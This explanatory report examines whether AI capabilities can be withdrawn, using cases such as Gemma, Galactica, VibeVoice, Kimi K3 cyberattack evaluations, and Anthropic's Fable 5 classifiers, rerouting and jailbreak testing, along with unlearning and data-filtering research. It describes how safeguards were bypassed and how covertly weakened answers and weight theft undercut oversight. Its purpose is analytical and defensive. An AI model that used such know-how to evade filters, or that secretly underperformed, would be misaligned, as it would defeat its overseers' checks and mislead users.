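Google announced on October 31 that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio but would keep the model on the API. In the post, which TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* reproduces, Google did not mention the senator. It said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended. AI Studio had required users to attest that they were developers, but this evidently did not keep others out.

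TechRadar reported that Google would restrict Gemma to API use, but this applied only to the copies on Google's machines. As VentureBeat noted, the Gemma family includes a version with 270 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which suits phones and laptops. Once people have downloaded such a model, they can run it without Google's API or an internet connection.

Google changed where people could chat with Gemma, but gave no sign of having changed the weights. The model could presumably still produce the same false story through the API, though not necessarily every time. A developer could build a chat page that uses the API, much as PizzaGPT's makers had done with OpenAI's API.

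Closing the chat page still dealt with part of the hazard. A false accusation does more damage when a reader believes it, and somebody who types a question into a Google website is more likely to believe the answer than a programmer who is testing a small model on a laptop. Closing the page was a sensible response if the hazard is that the public mistakes Gemma for a reference work, but it did very little if the hazard is that a Google model produces defamatory text at all. Blackburn was concerned with the second hazard. Her office told VentureBeat that companies should shut models down until they can control them, which Google could no longer do for the copies of Gemma that people had downloaded.

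### Galactica and VibeVoice

Meta had learned three years earlier that withdrawing a demo has little effect on published weights. In November 2022 it released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific documents, with a website where anyone could try it. Scientists soon found that it wrote confident nonsense in the style of a research paper. Vice reported that some of its citations combined real authors' names with papers that did not exist.

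Meta took down the Galactica demo website on November 17, three days after announcing the model. Papers with Code, the Meta project responsible for Galactica, said it had paused the demo but kept the models available "for researchers who want to learn more about the work", according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

Accounts differ on how open that offer was. The same article says that researchers had to ask for the models, while AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* describes all five as freely available on GitHub. The second account fits the surviving documents better. Papers with Code's *galai*, the project's code page, gave ordinary installation instructions and listed five models. A user's copy of it was still online in July 2026, and it still told readers that they could try the demo. (This shows that the code survived,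 though not that every one of the model files still downloads.)

The models ranged from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest would take up about a quarter of a gigabyte and could run on almost any laptop. The largest would take up about 240 gigabytes and needed a server with several expensive chips. People could use the demo without paying for that hardware, so closing the demo mattered most for access to the strongest model.

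Taking down the website also removed the only version that Meta could supervise. Vice reported that the website returned no results for queries such as "racism" and "AIDS", probably because of automatic filters. Such filters usually run on the company's server and don't come with the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards on a downloaded model.

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech model that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. Eleven days later, it announced that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the speech synthesis code. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's official page, does not say what these people had done. They may have been imitating someone without permission, which Microsoft's terms for the model prohibited.

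A group of volunteers, vibevoice-community (2025), had already saved the code. The group says it made its backup on September 4, the day before Microsoft's announcement, because Microsoft had taken the original page offline. It has since added features, including unofficial software for training the model on a new voice.

| Part of VibeVoice | What Microsoft did | What remained in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
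| Speech synthesis code | Removed it | The volunteers' copy, with additions |
| Smaller model's weights | Kept them online | Microsoft's own download |
| Larger model's weights | Disabled the download | Copies that users had uploaded |
| Online trial of the smaller model | Disabled it | Any trial that users set up for themselves |

Microsoft had withdrawn the program that runs the model, but the smaller model's weights were still in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The collection listed 35,100 downloads for the smaller model. Since the program was still available elsewhere, someone could combine the two and have what Microsoft had released in August.

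A copy of Microsoft's documentation in GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS* marks the larger model's download as disabled, but users had uploaded their own copies, including some made from earlier copies. One version, cstr's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, recorded 1,890 downloads in a single month. These downloads show that the larger model was easy to get long after Microsoft withdrew it, but not how many people used it or for what. Nobody can count the copies on private machines.

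Microsoft had also given up much of its legal control over VibeVoice by releasing it under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the work. The person who uploaded the copy in Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B* cited this license and invited any rights holder who disagreed to file a complaint.

Acting within hours instead of eleven days would not necessarily have helped. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model before the deletion and put it back online.

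A maker can still leave an ability out of later releases. In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model for live speech, which works with a set of prepared voices. According to the volunteers' documentation, the published version does not include voice cloning. However, anyone who wants to clone a voice can keep using the old model.

### When another model will do

Even when a company closes its apps and API, ends its contracts with resellers and wrappers, and never publishes the weights, the hazard can remain if a different model is good enough to cause it.

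A person who wants to do something harmful will normally choose the easiest way. If a task takes a minute in one company's app, an hour through its API, and two hours with a rival's downloadable model, closing the app raises the minimum time from a minute to an hour, and closing the API as well raises it to two hours. Destroying every copy of the company's model would then make the task no harder, because closing routes to one model cannot raise the effort above what the best substitute requires.

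How closely a substitute must match the original model to pose the same risk depends on the hazard. Almost any current language model can write a fake scientific abstract, so Galactica's disappearance would no longer protect anyone from those. Gemma's invented accusations against Senator Blackburn are less certain to recur, because another model might correctly say that there are none.

Cyberattacks are the best-measured case. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights. They compared it with the strongest American models of the time, whose weights are not public, and with GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

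One test simulated a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert around 20 hours. The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. It measures how far a model gets toward turning a flaw into a working attack. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

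| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

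The averages suggest that Kimi K3 was a poor substitute, but the two tests differ. It was no substitute for arbitrary code execution, at least on these 41 flaws. For an attack on a small, badly defended network, one success in ten may be enough, because the attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. However, a single success is weak evidence for that rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. A real company might also notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulated one had no defenders and the test didn't penalize setting off alarms.

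The table also overstates how useful the American models would be to an attacker. The institutes switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure the most they could do, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. An attacker is therefore choosing between a strong model that will often refuse and a weaker one that won't, and may reasonably prefer the weaker one.

Substitutes also improve. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an estimate by the British institute that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If this holds, people could download a model of similar strength roughly half a year after a company withdrew something that only the best closed models can do. However, the estimate describes general performance, so the delay for a particular hazard may be longer or shorter.

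The Decoder offers a possible reason why rivals might take longer to catch up in hacking. A senior American official has accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, of distilling Anthropic's Claude, which means training its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a rival that copied Claude's public answers would collect few examples of that skill. This would explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than on hacking, though so would other differences in training. If this explanation is right, closing a public route to a model also closes it to companies that want to build a substitute, so a suspension can delay the substitute as well as block the original.

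Once a capable model's weights are public, its maker can't later suspend access to the copies people have downloaded. Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training data for a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this doesn't change existing copies of K3. The British institute warns that the growing hacking capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

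Changing models takes some effort. Koebler found that hobbyists who had hit limits on Claude and Codex were moving to other models, including ones they could run themselves. He expected this to exclude many of the people who might benefit most from the practice, since running a model at home takes equipment and skill that a subscription does not. The same obstacles would discourage some people with worse intentions, but probably not those already good with computers.

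## Do refusals, filters and rerouting remove a capability?

Refusals, filters and rerouting usually leave a model's capability in place. Companies use them to block some of what a model can do while keeping it online. A refusal comes from the model itself, because its training has made it likely to decline certain requests. A filter is separate software, often a smaller AI model called a classifier, that blocks a request or an answer. Rerouting sends a blocked request to another model, usually a weaker one.

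Of these measures, only refusal training alters the main model's weights. It changes how likely the model is to help, and every copy of the weights carries that change. But a developer can keep a version without this training. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran many of its biological weapons tests on a "helpful-only" version that lacked the usual safeguards against harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, says the company expected this version and the final one to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities, though it did not compare them directly.

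A trained tendency also fails sometimes. Anthropic sent Mythos 5 harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, with no filters running, and judged 97.09% of the responses harmless. Fable 5, the public version with filters, scored 96.94% without a system prompt and 98.51% with the one from Anthropic's chat app. The system prompt cut Fable's failure rate by about half, from 3.06% to 1.49%, without changing the weights. The filters made no measurable difference on this test, probably because most of the requests fell outside the few subjects they cover.

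### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had the same weights, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was open to everyone. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend critical software, and lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them. It also planned to give a small number of biology researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards still running. The weights were the same, so what people could do with them depended on which program had admitted them.

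News coverage did not always distinguish blocking a capability from removing it. The Bloomberg Government headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests that the model lacked cybersecurity skills, but the article explains that Anthropic would block it from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. The article is right about the model, and the headline is defensible only as a description of the product.

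Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. This figure shows how rarely ordinary users encountered the filters. It doesn't measure how well the filters worked, because a session in which the classifiers missed a dangerous request would count as one in which the safeguards didn't trigger.

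### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose someone using Fable in the Claude app pastes in a report about a browser flaw and asks for a program that exploits it. A "probe" examines Fable's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, so Fable's weights must start processing the request before the probe can flag it. The probe passes suspicious traffic to a second classifier, itself a language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

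If a request for an exploit triggers Fable's classifiers, the app runs the same request on Opus. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse to write the exploit. Opus stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back to Fable. The original request may then trigger the classifiers again because it is still part of the conversation.

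The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so a document can cause a switch even when the user has typed nothing suspicious. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. API developers get a refusal with a stated reason by default, and rerouting only if they set it up.

Fable may do a fair amount of work on a long task before the classifiers flag it. When Anthropic ran Fable on ExploitBench, the test built on real flaws in Chrome, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. But Anthropic notes that its cybersecurity evaluations of Fable did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

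### What the weaker model can still do

Rerouting a request to another model takes away only the difference in capability between the two models, which varies by task. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards and compared it with Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit for a flaw in Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Progress toward a working exploit on ExploitBench | 78% | 40% |
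| Causing a memory error in open-source software, without hints | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in about 22. The test left out some of Firefox's defenses, so neither figure is a success rate against real browsers. A Fable user whose request is rerouted to Opus loses nearly all of this ability to write exploits, but the success rate for reproducing a known flaw falls by less than six percentage points.

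Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* stated that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That is roughly true of the Firefox exploits but clearly too strong for the easier tasks. Anthropic makes the narrower claim that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. Since Opus was already public, this is a reasonable argument that releasing Fable added little risk, but it doesn't mean that Fable's users can get no help with hacking.

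### Moving the boundary without retraining the model

In Fable 5's first two months, Anthropic changed what the public could get from it twice, once allowing less and once allowing more. It tightened the cybersecurity filter after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. Their discovery also led to a government order under which both models went offline in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

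Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws, so the technique had not exposed any skill unique to Fable. It had got through requests in what Anthropic calls the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block anyway. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may still obtain nothing dangerous, but people with innocent requests in that margin lose access to the better model.

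In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter, which at launch had blocked almost all biology questions, including many about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow, used the new rules to develop training data, and then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

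The company describes no change to Fable's weights. If someone asked Fable about a blood test in July, Opus may have answered instead. The same question would probably have reached Fable in late August, and that change did not require any new training on blood tests.

Anthropic made the change in its own apps and developer platform on August 6, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft's service to follow. For a time, a user could get an answer from Fable in Anthropic's app but not get one to the same question through a cloud company.

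Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported the 85% figure when Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, and a drop of roughly 60% in cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Both numbers appear to come from Anthropic, so the article confirms what the company announced but is not an independent measurement.

An 85% cut in fallbacks does not necessarily mean much more danger. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, of which one was dangerous. The new classifier would cut fallbacks by 85% whether it let through 850 harmless requests or 849 harmless requests and the dangerous one. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

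Customers give Anthropic a reason to keep loosening the filters. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Unlike Fable 5, Fable 5.1 let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. But Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks, and the model's filters still triggered more readily than those on Opus 5.

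### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with limits on work to develop frontier AI models, such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card's original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable would not hand these requests to another model, and users would not be able to see that a safeguard had acted. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

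The passage gave three examples of how Anthropic could make Fable less effective. "Prompt modification" changes the text that the model receives. A "steering vector" is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal activations to push its output in a particular direction. "Parameter-efficient fine-tuning" trains a small set of parameters, often new ones added to the model, and leaves most of the original weights unchanged. A company can apply any of these to flagged requests and run the unmodified model for all others, so even fine-tuning doesn't have to remove the capability.

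Anthropic was worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but without enforcement, the developers most willing to break those terms would have gained the most.

Many AI researchers objected to the secrecy. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. His objection holds only if the model still has the capability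 when Anthropic's own staff use it.

Hidden limits also make it harder to find out what a model can do. When a fallback is visible, a researcher knows that the answer came from Opus. A deliberately weakened answer under Fable's name looks like the best Fable can do, so someone testing whether it could design chips could have wrongly concluded that it couldn't.

Anthropic apologized the day after the launch and promised to make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them for weaknesses, so they have to be robust. Invisible ones, according to the company, can cover a narrower set of requests and produce fewer false alarms. Invisibility is an advantage because attackers who don't know they were flagged can't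 easily tell whether rewording a request worked. But honest users don't know they were flagged either, and they may build on a bad answer.

Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a system card review posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the hidden limits a serious mistake but argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable to develop frontier models.

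Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. On June 11, it revised the system card to describe a visible fallback to Opus, and its later help page lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that visibly switch models.

### When is a filter as good as a missing capability?

The blocked skill is, in practice, unavailable to a person who can use Fable only through Anthropic's filters and can't get past them. Filtering can be better than removing the skill because Anthropic can lift the filter for a hospital or a security team that needs the stronger model. But filtering works only if the filter recognizes dangerous requests, and outside testers got some past it.

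In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to defeat similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. Two attempts succeeded on particular tasks, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked across most cyberattack tasks. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards that Fable launched with. Its testers got answers to individual harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably complete a long one.

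Anthropic also built an automated attacker that tried to make its models complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under that model's normal safeguards. Fable's filters were much stronger, but the contest probably made them look somewhat better than they were. Participants had no API access for automating their attacks and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, but a real attacker might be able to do both.

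Anthropic expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but that may not be long enough to stop a well-funded criminal group that expects to earn millions. Anthropic plans to update the filters quickly if someone publishes a jailbreak that works broadly.

A classifier has to make difficult judgments even when no one is trying to trick it. Scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, after isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. As with phishing emails, the wording of a question about those toxins may not reveal whether a drug researcher or a poisoner is asking. If the classifier blocks all such questions, the researcher can't use the best model for them, but if it allows them, a poisoner can get answers by sounding like a researcher.

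The public also depends on Anthropic to keep these restrictions in place. As long as the company has the weights, it can admit more customers to Mythos or narrow a classifier to block fewer requests, and a competitor's release may give it a reason to do so. Anthropic has recently expanded the programs through which organizations can apply for Mythos.

The filters apply only to copies of the model that Anthropic and its partners run, so they would not restrain someone who stole the weights. Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such attackers were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

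## Can a capability be taken out of the weights?

Developers can remove some specific knowledge from a model's weights, though rarely for good, and they have had less success with general skills. The two main approaches are unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge, and data filtering, which leaves the relevant material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. Filtering has held up better, but it has to happen before training. A company that discovers a hazard after release can only try unlearning or train a new model.

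If either approach worked completely, then unlike disabling a feature, it would leave every copy of the new weights without the capability, including copies that people download.

### How one unlearning method works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for making a model unlearn it. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote questions close to dangerous knowledge but left out the most sensitive ones. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

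The method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. When a model reads a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text and its usual activations for everything else.

The developer collects hazardous text, such as research papers on dangerous viruses, and harmless text, such as Wikipedia articles. The developer also keeps an unchanged copy of the model for comparison and picks a random direction *u*, which stays fixed throughout. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity L, calculated at one chosen layer:

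F = average over hazardous tokens t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

R = average over harmless tokens t of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L = F + αR

h(t) stands for the activations of the model being trained, and h₀(t) for those of the unchanged copy. The double bars with the small 2 denote squared distance. F shrinks as hazardous text produces activations closer to the meaningless target c·u, where c sets the target's size. R stays small as long as harmless text produces the same activations as before. α sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving everything else.

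Li and colleagues needed to change only three layers. The later layers keep their old weights but receive input they can't use. The table shows three models' scores before and after RMU, including on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
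| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but the model lost much of its knowledge in the neighboring subjects of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

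"The WMDP Benchmark" offers some evidence that its unlearning method, RMU, removed knowledge from Yi-34B. An automated search for jailbreaks got the original model to answer in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. But the test covered only one question from each subject, and the paper acknowledges that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes so few layers. RMU was designed mainly for companies that host their own models and can apply it just before users get access. Someone who downloads the weights can train them again.

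### Has the model lost the knowledge or hidden it?

A model that answers a question wrongly after unlearning may still have the fact in its weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) counts a fact as removed only if the final weights reveal nothing about the correct answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

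Nobody can directly calculate how much unlearned information remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of different events, then retrain it briefly on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining data contains none of the tested answers, and the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another. If the model can answer the test questions again, the answers must still have been in its weights.

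Researchers tested RMU and two other unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts to be removed included the years of twentieth-century events and a version of the WMDP questions with less overlap between them. They set each method's strength so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. After retraining, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model after the same retraining.

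That figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have kept only about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. Most of the knowledge still survived. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of its knowledge of the years.

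Two checks of the test used invented people with random birth years. In the first, a model that had never learned the tested birth years scored at most 31.2% on them after retraining on other people's, so the retraining taught it very little about the tested ones. The second used a model built to hide birth years it knew. Its accuracy on them had fallen to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

Unlearning worked better on birthdays that a model had learned in a short extra round of training. Recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three methods but remained high for RMU. Researchers who test unlearning on recently added facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from the main training run.

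Failing to recover the facts proves less than recovering them, because they could still be in the weights in a form that this retraining doesn't reach. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which a tester can't divide into unrelated fifths because practice at one part improves the others.

### Stronger unlearning methods

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can retain unwanted knowledge even when its behavior shows no sign of it. They trained one model without the unwanted material and another with it, then trained the second to imitate the first until their outputs were almost identical. When the researchers then trained both on the unwanted material, the second model learned it much faster.

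"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" proposes unlearning a capability first, then training a new model with random weights to imitate the unlearned model. The new model doesn't inherit the weights in which the old knowledge may survive. The experiments used models with about 100 million parameters. One removed Korean but kept English, and another removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. The new models relearned the removed material much more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on data filtered to exclude it.

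Training a fresh model takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one. The copy's weights are (1 − m)θ + mβN, where θ is the unlearned weights, N is random noise and β sets the size of the noise. m runs from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which replaces them with noise. More damage makes the old knowledge harder to recover but takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a perfectly filtered model using 60% to 80% of the computation.

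The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a real model with about two billion parameters. The method made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair training, using an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original training data, and a company with more computing power could test this.

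Results from 2026 are mixed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and none prevented the model from relearning hazardous biology once the testers had tried enough training settings. A new method that looks robust may therefore still fail under settings its inventors didn't try.

Newer methods reduce how much of the capability returns after retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that brief retraining raised an unlearned Zephyr-7B model's accuracy on hazardous biology to 63%, almost exactly what Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning. With an added protection, accuracy reached only 36%, about 11 points above guessing. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to RMU that also reduced recovery, on the WMDP questions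 and on historical years.

*RepSelect* (2026) is a broader study, covering three models and five sets of unwanted material. It measures the probability that a model assigns to each token of an unwanted answer after retraining. The RepSelect method lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival method, while MMLU scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

RepSelect can beat weak rival methods by a large margin and still have a small effect. On material about animal abuse, it reduced probability by 13% per token. Over a 50-token answer, this would leave 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of the original probability of that exact sequence of words. The model might express the same content in many other ways, so the chance of some harmful answer could fall much less.

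### Leaving material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to see whether filtering the training data lasts longer than unlearning. Their filter first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. Documents with at least two such terms went to a small classifier, which determined whether they were kept. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

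The researchers noticed that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. (The 46% figure also makes RMU's results look odd. A model that merely lacked the facts could still pick the longest answer, so a score near 30% may mean that RMU disrupts how a model handles these questions as well as what it knows about them.)

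Filtering caused no observed loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the unlearning methods in the comparison withstood. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, while the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge after the same retraining. People often retrain downloaded models for harmless purposes, so they could undo a fragile safeguard by accident.

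O'Brien, Casper and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think good training text may be the main obstacle, and point out that the WMDP questions and data cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also fairly weak. They stopped training once the unfiltered version got half of the WMDP biology questions right, so the experiment doesn't show what filtering would do to a leading model.

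A finer filter can remove more of the unwanted knowledge with less harm to the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so a model could learn from an article on farming without the sentence about disease. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent reduction in computation was only about thirtyfold.

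The model whose training data was filtered by words and phrases scored around chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable effect on other subjects. It also gave nonsensical health advice, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text, a model treated with RMU matched the unfiltered one after one-thirteenth as many tokens as the filtered model needed. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging, although the largest models had only 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

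Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents the filter had removed, which made the model worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for models with about one billion parameters.

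| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

The 0.10 million tokens can't be compared directly with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies used different models, subjects and tests. Glarou and Jaggi measure when a model can predict medical text as well as before, and learning the vocabulary and style may account for much of that recovery. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues test whether a model can answer questions about particular facts. Neither number is a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

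Glarou and Jaggi's suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to regain by this measure, with little effect on general text. But the model could still relearn it from 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion it had originally trained on.

A developer can try to confine what a model learns from certain material to a designated set of parameters and then remove those parameters, instead of filtering the material out of the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that this preserved more of the wanted knowledge than filtering did, both in a small bilingual model and in an experiment on removing biology learned from Wikipedia. The removal was also hard to undo by retraining, but the method made the original training less efficient. A company could in principle keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the reduced one.

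Developers of biological models already rely on filtering their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open's training data left out many viral proteins. Experiments on medical text don't establish how well filtering works on a model of DNA or proteins, because such a model learns from biological sequences instead of sentences.

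### What a search tool can restore

Filtered models can still use the missing information when somebody supplies it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, with help from another AI model. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary.

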